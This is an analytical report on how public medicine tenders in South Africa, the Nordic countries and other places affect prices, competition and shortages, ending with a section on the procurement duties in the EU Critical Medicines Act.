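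South Africa's government tenders each category of medicine every two to three years. In most cases, price counts for 90 points and the bidder's black economic empowerment score for 10, so bidders earn no points for reliable delivery. Officials sometimes split an award, for instance when the volume is large or the best-scoring bidder has performed badly before, but did so for only about 5% of the items.

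Prices fell by around 40% or more in most categories. Cancer medicines became 70% cheaper and HIV medicines 85% cheaper. The decreases mostly lasted, although prices of tablets and anti-infectives jumped in the latest tenders.

To see whether competition survived, Wouters and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent:

- Four firms with 25% each: 4 × 25² = 2,500
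- One firm with 70% and three with 10% each: 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200

A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the American thresholds the study used, a market below 1,500 is competitive and one at 2,500 or above is highly concentrated. Tablets and other solid medicines rose from 886 to 1,187, still well within the competitive range. HIV medicines became less concentrated, falling from 2,701 to 2,054, while contraceptives rose from 1,439 to 2,676.

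These scores are more reassuring than they should be because each covers a whole category. Suppose a category contains ten medicines of equal value and ten different firms each win one of them. The category scores 10 × 10² = 1,000, which counts as "competitive" even though each medicine has only one supplier. A clinic that runs out of epilepsy tablets cannot replace them with the blood-pressure medicine another firm supplies. Wouters and colleagues acknowledge that category scores can hide trends in individual drug classes.

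A clearer warning sign is that the number of winners fell from 49 to 32 for solid medicines and from 25 to 13 for cancer medicines. Some of that drop may be because the government bought fewer different products. The study didn't measure shortages, so it can't show whether supply got worse as the number of winners fell.

It did find another threat to supply, unrelated to how bids are scored. In nine of 16 comparisons, the government's forecast of demand was off by more than 50%. For the 2012 tender, it expected to need 6.6 million packs of statins and bought 0.9 million. It bought 55% more stomach-acid drugs than it had forecast, then overestimated demand in the next tender. The forecasts don't bind the government, so a company that relied on the 2012 statin forecast would have been left with most of its stock. After that, a careful company might well produce less than the next forecast.

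### What a count of products hides

Gaudette (2025) reports in *Drug shortages in focus* that in Canada, 32% of off-patent medicines with several sellers were in shortage at least once in 2019–20, compared with 22% of those with one seller and 14% of patented medicines. He works for Canada's patented-medicine price board but was giving his own views. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that competition makes shortages more common.

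But they count two companies' versions of the same tablet as separate products. In an invented example, one medicine has a single maker, which is out of stock on 5% of days, and another has four makers, each out of stock on 10% of days. Counted by product, the second medicine looks twice as bad. But if its four makers fail independently and don't share an ingredient plant, all of them are out of stock on only 0.01% of days. Patients are then far safer with the second medicine, as long as the makers still in stock can cover the missing volume.

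Gaudette also counts shortages by active ingredient, treating an ingredient as short when products that make up at least 90% of its yearly sales are short on the same day. About 2% of ingredients met that test on most days in 2019–20, when 13% to 16% of products were short. He cites another Canadian study in which markets with a single generic maker had about twice the odds of a shortage. So having several sellers seems to protect patients while adding entries to the register. But Dutch groups with few makers did not run short more often, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

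### Contract length, re-entry, price and size

| | How long a win lasts | If the winner fails | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Two weeks | Next-cheapest company supplies at its own price | Frequent failures, few without a replacement |
| Sweden | One month | Two reserve products | Very low prices; effect on shortages unmeasured |
| Belgium | A few months | No arrangement | Second tender collapsed |
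| Hungary (pemetrexed) | Unclear | Rivals had left | Supply problems, then a higher price |
| South Africa | Two to three years | Buyers pay steep premiums outside the contract | Lower prices, fewer winners |

Contract length matters most to the companies that lose. If five equally good companies compete, each can expect to win about five times a year with two-week rounds, but only once in ten years with two-year exclusive contracts. The average share of sales is the same, but few companies would keep a product going for a decade in the expectation of one win. Danish generic makers told Vogler and colleagues that they like their system for the same reason, because a company that loses can try again almost at once.

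Andalusia, in southern Spain, used two-year exclusive contracts for years and saved an estimated €540 million. According to Epstein, some winners could not or would not deliver and walked away, leaving the health service without a reserve supplier. New Zealand may be a counterexample. Its drug buyer, assessing its own policy, says sole-supply contracts have given the country fewer supply problems than most.

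International sales data give some support to the argument about losing bidders. Gaudette reports the share of off-patent medicines for which one company has more than half of sales. In Sweden, which holds monthly rounds, this share fell from 87% in 2010 to 72% in 2022. In the Netherlands, where contracts usually last one or two years, it rose from 76% to 79%. Part of the Swedish result follows from the monthly rounds themselves, because companies that take turns winning will share the annual total even if each dominates its own month. Germany fits the argument less well, because its rebate contracts typically last two years but its share barely moved, from 73% to 72%.

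Very short contracts also mean that a Danish company must have its stock ready before it knows whether it will win, because making a generic takes around six months. That may be one reason so many winning packs are missing on the first day. The long commitments that Wosińska recommends for American hospitals solve this problem for the companies that get them, but may shut out their competitors.

Frequent tenders help only if losing companies can return. In South Africa, registering a medicine can take up to three years, and getting a new ingredient source approved can take two. Plants that make contraceptives or tuberculosis medicines often can't make anything else because of the risk of contamination, so a company that loses the tender often has to close the plant. Wouters and colleagues suggest this is one reason those two markets became less competitive. Makers of ordinary tablets can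 switch to other products, and many can sell the same tablets at higher prices in South Africa's private sector while they wait for the next tender.

Letting companies change their prices seems to help when they have competitors. A Danish or Swedish company with rising costs can ask for a higher price in the next round, while a Chinese winner with a fixed price may have to sell at a loss or break its contract. The drawback for Danish buyers is that prices jump suddenly when a medicine runs short. In Hungary, the price of pemetrexed also rose, but by then no competitor was left to undercut it.

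Country size explains little of the difference in results. Denmark is the smallest of the five and has had much less trouble than Belgium, which is similar in wealth and health system. South Africa has by far the largest population and lost a third of its tender winners for solid medicines. Size may matter more for individual medicines. In the Danish agency's charts, between about 100 and 240 of the packs that wholesalers can't deliver aren't in any group of interchangeable products, so there is no next-cheapest bid for them, however often Denmark holds a new round.

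## Multi-winner tenders and points for reliability

When the winner of a Danish tender fails to deliver, the next-cheapest company takes over, but that company never promised to have enough packs. A multi-winner tender can secure such promises in advance by dividing the contract among several suppliers. A scored award can instead give points for stock or other safeguards, to help reliable bidders win. Sverrisson (2024), in *MEAT criteria and specifically environmental criteria in the Nordics/Norway*, recommends both, along with larger stocks and a willingness to pay more. He is a project manager at Sykehusinnkjøp, which buys medicines for Norway's public hospitals and has tried most of these ideas.

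### Bids with a price and a quantity

A 2023 Hungarian design details how a multi-winner tender could work. Public research money funded it, and staff of Medicines for Europe, the manufacturer Teva, the OECD and Hungary's health insurance fund gave input.

Each bidder commits to a price and a quantity it can deliver. The buyer announces what share of the market each rank will get, then ranks the bids by price. A winner may normally sell no more than its rank's share and no more than the quantity it offered. If a higher-ranked supplier leaves part of its share unfilled, the next one may exceed its own share, up to the combined share of its rank and those above it.

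Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals need one million packs and the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%:

| Supplier | Price per pack | Quantity offered | Share for its rank | Sales | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0.50 | 500,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 | €250,000 |
| B | €0.55 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | €220,000 |
| C | €0.62 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | €62,000 |

A could have sold 600,000 packs but offered only 500,000. B is allowed to make up the difference because the top two ranks have a combined share of 900,000, so B sells 400,000 packs and C sells the last 100,000. The total is €532,000, or 6.4% more than a million packs would cost at A's price. Dividing the contract could cost more than this, since all three companies might have bid lower prices if they had been competing for the whole volume.

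Now suppose A's plant closes before it delivers anything. If C has made 300,000 packs, B and C can deliver the 700,000 they offered between them, and hospitals are short of 300,000. But under the design, the buyer publishes all the bids, and suppliers then plan their production around what they expect to sell. C expects to sell only 100,000 packs. If it makes no more than that, hospitals have 500,000, half of what they need.

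A fine might persuade C to make the rest, but it is unclear whether C would owe one under the design, because one penalty rule exempts a supplier that has reached its market share, as C has. One proposed fine multiplies the number of missing packs by the difference between the supplier's price and the next-highest price. A would owe 500,000 × €0.05 = €25,000, which covers the extra cost of buying from B but not the harm if no supplier has the packs. C would owe nothing because no winner has a higher price. The buyer could instead charge a percentage of the missing packs' value or ban the supplier from later tenders, though harsh penalties may deter bidders.

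If the winners can't meet demand, any company may sell at its own price. Otherwise, losing bidders get no reimbursed sales until the next tender, so they may leave the market, as they may after a single-winner tender.

The design also includes a preparation period, so that companies can make the medicine after they know the result. The joint tenders of Denmark, Norway and Iceland already allow a long time for this. Bidding for a group of antibiotics closed in April 2024, eleven months before the contracts began. Bidding for a group of cancer medicines closed in May 2026, more than 16 months before the contracts start, according to Mercell's *Joint Nordic Procurement of Pharmaceuticals 2027 NF2.701.b*. Elsewhere in Europe, the first delivery is often due less than 60 days after the award.

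### Backup suppliers and linked lots

Few buyers routinely choose several winners. For *Off-Patent Biologicals and Biosimilars Tendering in Europe* (2021), Barbier, Simoens and colleagues surveyed 60 hospital pharmacists and purchasers and interviewed 28 purchasers and suppliers. Of the survey respondents, 9% said they organized tenders with several winners, 46% generally chose one, and 46% used both arrangements. The survey is small and covers biological medicines, which cost more than ordinary generics.

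More than any other change, interviewees recommended keeping several suppliers in the market, though purchasers worried about the extra work. Interviewees also said the volume must be large enough to divide and each winner needs a guaranteed share. They advised against contracts in which one company makes all the sales and the others serve only as backups.

Amgros' *Joint Nordic Tender Specifications* (2020), a draft tender for the cancer drug methotrexate, provided for up to five ranked suppliers. Hospitals would normally buy from the first and turn to the others if it failed to deliver or if its product didn't suit certain patients or equipment. A company could ask for a higher price if it ended up in a lower rank. But a supplier had no duty to deliver if the buyers put its expected sales at zero, so a hospital could have contracts with four backup suppliers and still be unable to get the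 drug from any of them.

In 2024, Denmark, Norway and Iceland divided their joint antibiotic tender by territory. For ampicillin, Norway was one lot, and Denmark and Iceland together were the other. The buyers wanted a different supplier for each lot, according to OpenProcurements' *Joint Nordic Procurement of Pharmaceuticals* (2024). If the same company made the best offer for both, it would get Norway and the runner-up would get Denmark and Iceland.

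Each winner thus has its own market, and hospitals don't have to handle several versions of the drug. Barbier and colleagues note that England similarly assigns different winners to different regions. However, ampicillin use is much higher in Norway than in the other two countries combined. If Norway's supplier failed, the other winner would need to produce more than three times its usual amount to supply everyone, and the linking rule doesn't require it to have that capacity.

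### Winners that share an ingredient plant

The Nordic rule also requires the suppliers to be different companies, but not to use different ingredient plants. The rule applied to piperacillin-tazobactam, the antibiotic that ran short worldwide in 2016 after an explosion at one Chinese plant.

An invented example shows how much a shared plant matters. Suppose each supplier's own factory has a 5% chance of failing in a year, each ingredient plant has a 3% chance, and all failures are independent. If failures in the same year overlap, the chance that no supplier can deliver is:

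| Arrangement | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| One winner | 7.9% |
| Two winners, same ingredient plant | 3.2% |
| Three winners, same ingredient plant | 3.0% |
| Two winners, separate ingredient plants | 0.6% |

A second winner removes more than half of the risk, even if it uses the same ingredient plant as the first. A third winner using that plant lowers the risk very little further, because the risk can't fall below the 3% chance that the shared plant fails. Two winners with separate plants are much safer than three that share one.

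As with the Canadian figures, counting shortages by product would make this arrangement look worse than a single winner, because the chance that at least one of the two fails is 15.1%.

A buyer can avoid a shared plant only if it knows where the ingredients come from. In *Perceptions of non-price criteria in pharmaceutical tenders*, a master's thesis written in collaboration with Sykehusinnkjøp, Wangen and Pettersen (2022) found that Norwegian buyers lacked this information for antibiotics. Sykehusinnkjøp now asks for it in several tenders.

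### Higher prices and easier collusion

Bidders have less reason to cut prices when they can sell something without coming first. With three bidders and three places, nobody can lose completely. In the first example, C could have doubled its price to €1.24 and still sold 100,000 packs, costing the buyer an extra €62,000, unless the buyer rejected the bid as too expensive. The interviewees in Barbier and colleagues' study saw weaker price pressure as an advantage because it may keep more suppliers in the market. The buyer has to weigh that benefit against the higher prices.

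Dividing the contract could also make it easier for companies to collude. Suppose a pack costs €0.45 to make, and three companies agree to bid about €0.62 and take turns at winning. In a single-winner tender for a million packs, a company whose turn it is to lose could secretly bid €0.61 and earn €160,000 instead of nothing. If the contract were split 60%, 30% and 10%, a company due to come third would earn €17,000 by keeping the agreement and €96,000 by breaking it. Its gain from cheating would be €79,000, about half the gain in the single-winner tender.

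Publishing every bid, as the Hungarian design requires, would also let colluding companies see which of them had cheated. This argument is about incentives and is not evidence that medicine makers have colluded in such tenders. Setting a price ceiling and choosing fewer winners than there are bidders would reduce both problems, but many tenders attract too few bidders to leave any out.

### Markets with one bidder

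Even three countries buying together may not find two suppliers. Amgros' *Joint Nordic Procurement of Pharmaceuticals* (2021) describes a joint antibiotics tender in which six of the ten lots received one bid, three received two and one ended without a contract. The buyers gave 50 points for price, 30 for the environment and 20 for security of supply, but these weights could not affect who won the six lots with one bid.

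Competition may have lowered prices considerably. Five of the six single-bid contracts were worth more than the buyers had estimated. The metronidazole contract, which drew two bids, was worth €450,000, while the buyers had estimated about €4.3 million. The estimates are rough, because the buyers based them on list prices and past use.

Splitting some of these contracts would have left very little for each winner. A contract for gentamicin, another antibiotic, was worth €354,000 across three countries. A 10% share would have brought in about €35,000 over the whole contract, and many companies would not maintain a licence and keep stock for that amount.

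The 2024 rule allows for this by letting the same company win both linked lots if no other company makes a valid offer. Barbier and colleagues suggest that single-winner tenders may work better for buyers as small as a single hospital, since companies that lose at one hospital can still win at another.

### What a reliability point is worth

A tender that awards points for both price and reliability can favour a reliable supplier without dividing the contract. How much more that supplier can charge and still win depends on the points available for each and the formula that turns prices into points.

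Take the ratio formula from the start of the report, which gives a bid at twice the lowest price half of the price points. Suppose price is worth P points, and the more expensive bidder leads by D points on reliability and is equal on everything else. It wins if its price is less than P ÷ (P − D) times the lowest price. The table shows the largest premium at which it at least ties:

| Points for price | Points for reliability | Premium if one bidder has full marks and the other none | Premium if one has 8 out of 10 and the other 5 |
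|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| 80 | 20 | 33% | 8.1% |
| 50 | 20 | 67% | 13.6% |
| 25 | 10 | 67% | 13.6% |

The third row uses the weights of the 2021 Nordic antibiotics tender. The last row uses the weights of a Norwegian scoring model that Monsen and Sverrisson presented to suppliers in *Experiences from tendering with MEAT criteria in Norway/Nordics* (2024). Price gets half as many points in the Norwegian model as in the Nordic tender, but the premium is the same because reliability is worth 40% as much as price in both.

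Norway's 10 reliability points consist of 7 for stock and 3 for information on the countries of production. Another 35 points go to ease of use, packaging and product range, and 30 to the environment. A 10-point lead on the environment can therefore cancel out a rival's perfect score for reliability. Since January 2024, Norwegian public buyers have had to give the environment a weight of 30%, or set mandatory requirements if those would help the environment more, but the law guarantees no such weight for reliability.

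A different price formula changes the premium even if the weights stay the same. If price points fell in a straight line from the maximum at the lowest price to zero at twice that price, the 67% in the last two rows would become 40%.

Another weakness of the ratio formula is that a losing bid can decide which of two other companies wins. Suppose price is worth 50 points. A bids €1.00, while B bids €1.15 and scores 5 points more than A on the other criteria combined. B scores 6.5 points less than A on price, so A wins. Then a third company bids €0.50 but does so badly on the other criteria that it can't win. A now gets 25 points for price and B gets 21.7, a gap of only 3.3, so B wins. B could exploit this by persuading another company to submit the low bid.

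### What happened in Norway

Monsen and Sverrisson, who both work for Sykehusinnkjøp, analysed a tender for anti-infectives and another for off-patent cancer medicines. The tenders covered 197 contracts with environmental requirements, but only 54 of those had competing bids. In 21 of the 54, the winner did not have the best price score. Of those winners, 13 were less than 20% more expensive than the cheapest bidder, three were 20% to 50% more expensive, and five were over 50% more.

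The criteria changed who won, sometimes at a high price, but it's less clear that they made supply more reliable. In 11 of the 21 cases, the winner had the best scores for both quality and the environment, and in another five it had the best score only for the environment. The figures don't show how often the points for supply decided the winner.

Prices did not rise overall. Average discounts increased, and the new cancer contracts saved 90 million kroner a year compared with the previous ones, according to Sykehusinnkjøp's *Experience Report Environment* (2024). The number of bidders stayed about the same. Sykehusinnkjøp, which was assessing its own work, attributes this to several years of making its tenders more predictable for suppliers. It already scored bids on quality before it added environmental criteria, so the results don't show what would happen if a buyer that had judged bids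 on price alone began scoring them on other criteria too.

These results also don't show whether winners delivered more reliably. In interviews for Wangen and Pettersen's thesis, suppliers and practitioners largely agreed that rewarding environmental performance could help keep antibiotic suppliers in the market. This is a prediction, made partly by people who would benefit from higher prices. The national centre for hospital medicine shortages, Mangel- og beredskapssenteret, still handled many shortages in 2025.

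### Points for paperwork

A company can earn points by improving its operations or by improving its answers, and better answers are usually cheaper. In Sykehusinnkjøp's tenders, a supplier chooses an answer from a list, and each answer starts with a score from 0 to 10. Staff deduct points for missing or contradictory details. Monsen and Sverrisson compared the answers that suppliers chose with the marks they received:

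| Requirement | Answers claiming full marks | Answers given full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Certified environmental management at the ingredient plant (anti-infectives) | 12 | 1 |
| The same (cancer medicines) | 22 | 9 |
| Certified standard against antibiotic pollution (anti-infectives) | 8 | 2 |
| Routines for limiting medicine residues in wastewater (cancer medicines) | 117 | 117 |
| Name and address of the ingredient maker (anti-infectives) | 70 | 62 |
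| The same (cancer medicines) | 166 | 163 |

The large gaps don't prove that suppliers lied, since many had only failed to name their certificate or to state whether an agreement with the manufacturer covered it. But where suppliers only had to confirm that they had wastewater routines, staff accepted every claim. For the antibiotic standard, a supplier could get the highest score once the certification process had started.

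Sykehusinnkjøp can ask for documents, and the answers bind the supplier after the award, but checking them takes staff time. By the time of its report, Sykehusinnkjøp had held follow-up meetings on environmental work with four of the about 80 suppliers that take part in tenders scoring more than price. One supplier said that more than 20 people helped gather information for a bid. Large companies can spread that work over many products, while a small one may decide not to bid. Sykehusinnkjøp left environmental criteria out of its largest tenders for injectables and other medicines, where many products have only one supplier, partly because it feared losing bidders.

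The last two rows of the table matter most for reliability. Sykehusinnkjøp asks for the ingredient maker's name to assess the risk of failed deliveries, but gives full marks just for providing it. Two bidders that depend on the same plant can both get full marks, and so can a bidder whose only source is a plant with a poor record. The criterion does little to rank bidders because almost all of them get the points, but the information is still valuable if the buyer uses it to choose winners with different plants.

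Even when a tender rewards real capacity, bidders will add the cheapest kind first. In Norway's scoring model, full marks for stock could offset a price up to 39% higher than that of a rival with none. If full marks required six months' stock, holding it might cost about 3% of sales, on the same assumptions as in the German example. Every serious bidder should then build the stock, and the points would no longer help buyers choose between them. A second ingredient source costs far more and may earn no points. Buyers who score reliability could therefore end up with large stocks from suppliers that all depend on the same plant.

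A supplier's delivery record is harder to fake than a plan or a certificate. Yet only 16% of respondents in Barbier and colleagues' survey considered suppliers' records in earlier tenders when deciding who could bid, while a fifth considered production capacity and 27% considered finances. Delivery records also have drawbacks. New companies don't have one, and most suppliers that are fragile would still have a good one, which is also a problem with Wosińska's proposed delivery bonus.

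### Required stocks

A buyer can also require every winner to hold stock, and German insurers must impose this requirement. Sykehusinnkjøp requires suppliers to keep safety stock for hospitals and has been developing a system for them to report their stock levels, so that it can spot shortages early.

Norwegian hospitals have good reason to pay for reliable supply. When a medicine runs out, a replacement without a Norwegian licence costs 10 to 30 times the tender price, according to Monsen and Sverrisson. At those prices, replacing 1% of a year's volume adds 9% to 29% to the yearly bill for that medicine.

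The evidence is better for stocks than for multi-winner tenders or reliability points, because medicines with compulsory stocks in Switzerland were less prone to shortages. The Swiss government chooses which medicines to include, and its choice could bias that result in either direction. The result overstates the effect of stocks if the government favours medicines with dependable makers, and understates it if the government picks medicines that are already at risk.

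Holding a reserve can also be much cheaper than splitting a contract. In the example with one million packs, a three-month reserve is 250,000 packs, worth €125,000 at A's price. If financing and storage cost 6% of that a year, the reserve costs €7,500, compared with €32,000 for splitting the contract among three suppliers.

If a sole supplier stops delivering, the reserve lasts three months, but another company needs at least about six months to make a generic. If B and C are still delivering 500,000 packs a year, the reserve has to cover only half of demand and lasts six months. Having both the reserve and multiple winners costs €39,500 a year, or 7.9% of what a million packs would cost at A's price.

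A reserve also doesn't keep losing bidders in the market, and its stock may have the same defect that caused the shortage. When regulators recalled contaminated valsartan in 2018, months of reserve stock made with the same ingredient would have been recalled too.

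## The EU Critical Medicines Act

Until now, most European buyers have decided whether to split contracts, score bidders on reliability or require suppliers to hold stocks. The Critical Medicines Act, an EU regulation, will require public buyers in all 27 member states to take some measure to secure supply whenever they tender a critical medicine. For some medicines, they will also have to favour European production. The first requirement leaves buyers so much choice that many could still award contracts on price alone. The second is more specific, but a medicine's place of production only roughly indicates how reliable its supply will be.

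### From proposal to agreement

The European Commission proposed the Act on 11 March 2025 without an impact assessment, and a staff working document followed that September, according to a Council of the EU note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 2 December 2025. Parliament adopted its own on 20 January 2026 by 503 votes to 57, with 108 abstentions, and negotiations began two weeks later, according to the European Parliament's *Critical Medicines Act* (2026). Members had rallied behind the Act partly because the US was accusing Europe of "free-loading" through low medicine prices and trying to bring production home, according to EU Reporter's *Parliament draws the battle lines on Europe’s Critical Medicines Act* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the night of 11 May.

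The three institutions had wanted different things. The Commission's proposal barred buyers from relying on price alone. For medicines that depend on a few foreign countries, it also required them to favour European makers where this was justified. The governments wanted to go further on price by giving resilience criteria precedence over it, according to the Council of the EU's *New rules for critical medicines in the EU*. Šaravanja's *Kraj gomilanju zaliha na štetu drugih?* (2026) reports that Parliament's lead negotiator, the Croatian member Tomislav Sokol, pushed for the "Made in Europe" preference.

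They also disagreed about cooperation between countries. The Commission wanted at least nine countries to ask before it would buy medicines on their behalf. The governments wanted six, and the agreement requires five. Parliament's plan would have let the Commission move medicines from one country's stockpile to another as a last resort, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *EU Advances Critical Medicines Act for Securing EU API Supply* (2026). Under the agreement, a steering group of medicines agencies can only recommend that governments relax their stock rules to help a country in need.

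### When the duties begin

Parliament adopted the agreed Act on 25 November 2026 by 592 votes to 35, with 30 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The Council, which represents the governments, also has to adopt the Act formally, although Šaravanja calls the legislative process complete. Neither this adoption nor publication in the EU's Official Journal seems to have happened by early December. The Council is unlikely to refuse, because the governments' ambassadors endorsed the text in June.

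The Act enters into force 20 days after publication, but it applies only once the EU has published its first official list of critical medicines. Buyers must follow the new procurement rules only in tenders they launch after that.

The list depends on a separate law, the reform of the EU's general pharmaceutical legislation, which enters into force on 23 December 2026. Most of the reform applies from December 2028, but some of its tools against shortages, including evaluations of critical medicines' supply chains, apply immediately, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). The list could therefore appear in 2027, though any delay to it would also delay the duties. Sokol expects the first purchases under the Act in 2027.

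The European preference may start later still, because it applies to a medicine only after an evaluation has found that the EU depends heavily on one or a few foreign countries for it. The European Medicines Agency is already assessing a first set of medicines, according to *EU Critical Medicines Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

### What every buyer must do

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which the ambassadors endorsed, covers medicines whose absence can seriously harm patients. Medicines agencies identified 276 of these in 2024, and most medicines on the official list will be older and off-patent.

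The duties apply to public buyers whose purchases fall under EU procurement law, which leaves out small contracts. They also don't cover most medicines that reach patients through pharmacies and reimbursement. Governments can choose to include pricing and reimbursement measures for these medicines in the national programmes that the Act requires. If private insurers don't count as public buyers, the duties would not apply to the Dutch preference policy at all.

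In a tender for a critical medicine, the buyer must set requirements that "effectively promote" resilience of supply. These must support a diversity of sources for the active ingredient and, where applicable, for the finished medicine. They must also reward reliable suppliers that follow the rules. Requirements on stocks, punctual delivery and supply-chain management are optional. The buyer can put its requirements into at least one of four places:

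- the conditions for taking part in the tender
- the technical specifications of the product
- the award criteria, alongside price
- the terms of the contract

The Act defines resilience by its result, a supply that continues to meet demand even during disruptions. A buyer can't observe that result when comparing bids, so it has to judge them by something it can check, such as stocks or the number of ingredient sources.

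### Resilience and price

Only the third option changes how the buyer chooses among qualifying bids. A hospital group could instead require every bidder to have two approved ingredient plants and then give the contract to the cheapest. This would raise the minimum, as Germany's stock rule does, but give bidders no reason to exceed it. The operative articles omit the governments' demand that resilience take precedence over price. The preamble describes award criteria that recognize quality alongside price as "essential levers", but the articles don't make them compulsory.

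That isn't necessarily a bad result, because a strict minimum can protect supply better than a few points that a low price easily outweighs. But a buyer with little staff time could choose the least demanding contract clause it can find, such as a promise to deliver on time, and call that a resilience requirement. It would then have to explain how the clause diversifies ingredient sources or rewards reliable suppliers. Much depends on how strictly courts and the Commission interpret "effectively". The Commission has 12 months from the Act's entry into force to issue guidelines, so the duties could begin before buyers know what satisfies them.

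The Act is also cautious about dividing contracts. Buyers must "consider, where appropriate" choosing several winners, which they can do and still choose one.

### When buyers must favour European production

When the supply of a medicine depends heavily on one or a few countries outside the EU, the buyer has to use at least one of two methods. The first is to divide the tender into lots and reserve one or more, covering at least half of the total volume, for suppliers whose medicine and active ingredient both come from the EU. The second is to give points in proportion to the share of production in the EU, with enough weight to affect the result. The buyer may add extra points for suppliers that make at least half of their product and its active ingredient in the EU.

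The lots resemble Germany's European lots for antibiotics, many of which attracted no valid bid. But the German law requires only one award for a European source, while the EU rule sets aside at least half of the volume. A lot with no valid bid would therefore leave much more of the volume without a supplier.

With the points method, the result depends on how much weight European production gets. If a European medicine costs 20% more than an imported one and the bids are otherwise equal, the ratio formula common in scored tenders produces a tie when price has 85.7 points and European production has 14.3. If European production had only 10 points and price had 90, the imported medicine would still win, so the weighting would not change the outcome.

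The preference lasts as long as the medicine remains on the list and highly dependent on foreign supply, and for at least five years after the Commission last designated it as such. Five years of preference in every member state might justify investing in a new ingredient plant that Germany's two-year contracts would not. However, the preference doesn't guarantee any particular plant a contract.

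The Act may also make it easier to build a plant. Companies can ask their government to recognize a plant for critical medicines as a "strategic project", which brings faster permits and better access to public money. A company that accepts the money must give priority to supplying the EU.

### Four exceptions

Buyers may depart from these rules if they justify it in writing and one of the following applies:

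- Only one company can supply the medicine, and there is no reasonable substitute.
- A similar tender by the same buyer in the previous two years drew no suitable bids.
- Following the rules would force the buyer to pay disproportionate costs.
- An unforeseeable emergency leaves no time for a normal tender.

The cost exception could become the widest. According to the preamble, a buyer may presume that a bid is disproportionately expensive if it exceeds the budget the buyer set and documented before the tender. Suppose a hospital group paid €0.50 a pack last year and budgets the same again. A European bid of €0.60 is over budget, so the group can presume it is too expensive. Whether the rules against price-only buying apply would then depend on the group's budget, which probably reflects years of price competition.

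A losing European bidder could challenge the decision, since the written justification is open to verification and redress. The preamble also guides how the articles are interpreted, although it has less legal force than they do. But the company that wants the rules applied would have to bring the challenge.

Read literally, each exception also lifts all the requirements at once. If no European maker bids for the lot reserved for European makers, the buyer may drop both the European preference and the general duty to promote resilience in its next tender. Yet stocks and a second foreign source matter most for medicines that have no European maker. The guidelines could tell buyers to drop only the requirement that caused the problem.

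### What a European plant protects against

Lawmakers had several reasons to favour European production. The Act's stated aims include "strategic autonomy", and Sokol also wants to protect existing industry and attract new plants. A European factory serves those aims regardless of where else the medicine is made. For preventing shortages, however, the place of production is a proxy, and its value depends on where the other plants are.

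Take a medicine whose active ingredient comes from plants that each have a 3% chance of failing in a year. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that an export ban or a blocked trade route stops all shipments from Asia, and a 1% chance that something such as an energy crisis stops every plant in Europe. If these invented risks are independent, failures in the same year overlap and any one plant can cover all demand, the chance of losing every source is:

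| Ingredient plants | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| One in Europe | 4.0% |
| Two in Asia | 2.1% |
| Two in Europe | 1.1% |
| One in Europe and one in Asia | 0.2% |

Adding a European plant to an Asian supply chain greatly lowers the risk of a shortage, because few events could stop both at once. The Act is meant for this situation. But replacing two Asian plants with a single European one nearly doubles the risk. The Act's preamble includes a warning against depending on one supplier, "irrespective of whether established in the Union or outside".

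The points method doesn't reflect this. If European production is worth 20 points, a bidder that buys everything from one European plant gets all 20. A bidder that buys half from Europe and half from Asia gets 10, although in the example it is only about one-twentieth as likely to lose every source. Extra points for reaching 50% leave the 10-point gap unchanged, because the wholly European bidder gets them too. A buyer could correct for this by also giving points for a second source, and the general duty to support diversification is a reason to do so.

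However, if every other supplier relies on the same Asian plants, a bidder that uses only European ingredients adds diversity to the market, even though its own supply chain has none. Its effect on risk therefore depends on what everyone else buys. A buyer that scores bids one at a time can't measure this effect, and neither can a country that doesn't know its neighbours' suppliers.

Those neighbours will be following the same rule. Suppose only one European plant makes the ingredient and buyers in all 27 countries reserve half of their volume for that plant. It would then supply half of Europe's tendered volume, and its failure would hit every country at once. In the American cisplatin shortage, the loss of a plant with about half of the market led cancer centres to ration treatment. The five-year minimum could make matters worse, because buyers must keep favouring European plants even if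 production has since moved to Europe and ended the original dependence.

### What the place of production leaves out

The last row of the table assumes that either plant can supply everyone. If each can make only its usual half, hospitals run short whenever either one stops, which has a probability of 8.7% a year. The Act lets buyers require stocks to fill such a gap, but the European preference is based on where a plant is located and gives no credit for a production line that could double its output.

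It also does not show where the plant gets its chemicals. The preference covers the medicine and its active ingredient, but not the starting materials for the ingredient. If China stopped exporting starting materials, a European ingredient plant that buys them there would have to stop production soon after its Asian competitors. The Act does cover starting materials elsewhere, by allowing plants that make them to become strategic projects too.

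The American shortage figures showed that domestic plants aren't always more reliable. European plants did much better in those figures, but a company that wins a protected lot with an old plant has no particular reason to modernize it.

A new source in another non-EU country could also reduce dependence on China or India, perhaps at lower cost than a European one. The Act encourages partnerships with such countries, and a buyer could count plants there towards diversification. The European preference gives those plants no advantage, although the EU's trade commitments may entitle some foreign suppliers to equal treatment.

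The place of production is easier to check than most safeguards, but the check depends on which steps count as manufacturing. Importing, relabelling, quality testing and putting finished blister packs into boxes don't count as European manufacturing. Sealing tablets into the blister packs seems to count, because the Act excludes only packaging that doesn't touch the medicine. A company could therefore ship loose tablets from India, pack them in Europe and claim part of the points. Under the preamble, buyers should consider which manufacturing steps add the most value, which would limit the credit for packing. Buyers may rely on evidence from bidders if it lets them verify the claims independently.

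### Stocks and joint purchases

The Act is stricter about stocks than about most other safeguards, because one country's reserve can cause a shortage in another. National stock requirements must have no negative impact in other member states. Sokol says some countries hold up to six months' stock, to the detriment of others, and that the Act now forbids this. The text requires stocks to be proportionate and governments to consider how quickly companies must build them, but it doesn't ban large stocks as such.

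The speed at which a company must build a reserve matters because the reserve takes extra packs only while it is growing. Suppose one country buys 20% of a company's European output and requires six months' stock. The reserve then equals 10% of the company's yearly output. If the company has six months to build it, it must produce 20% more over those months or take packs away from other countries. If it has two years, it needs to produce only 5% more.

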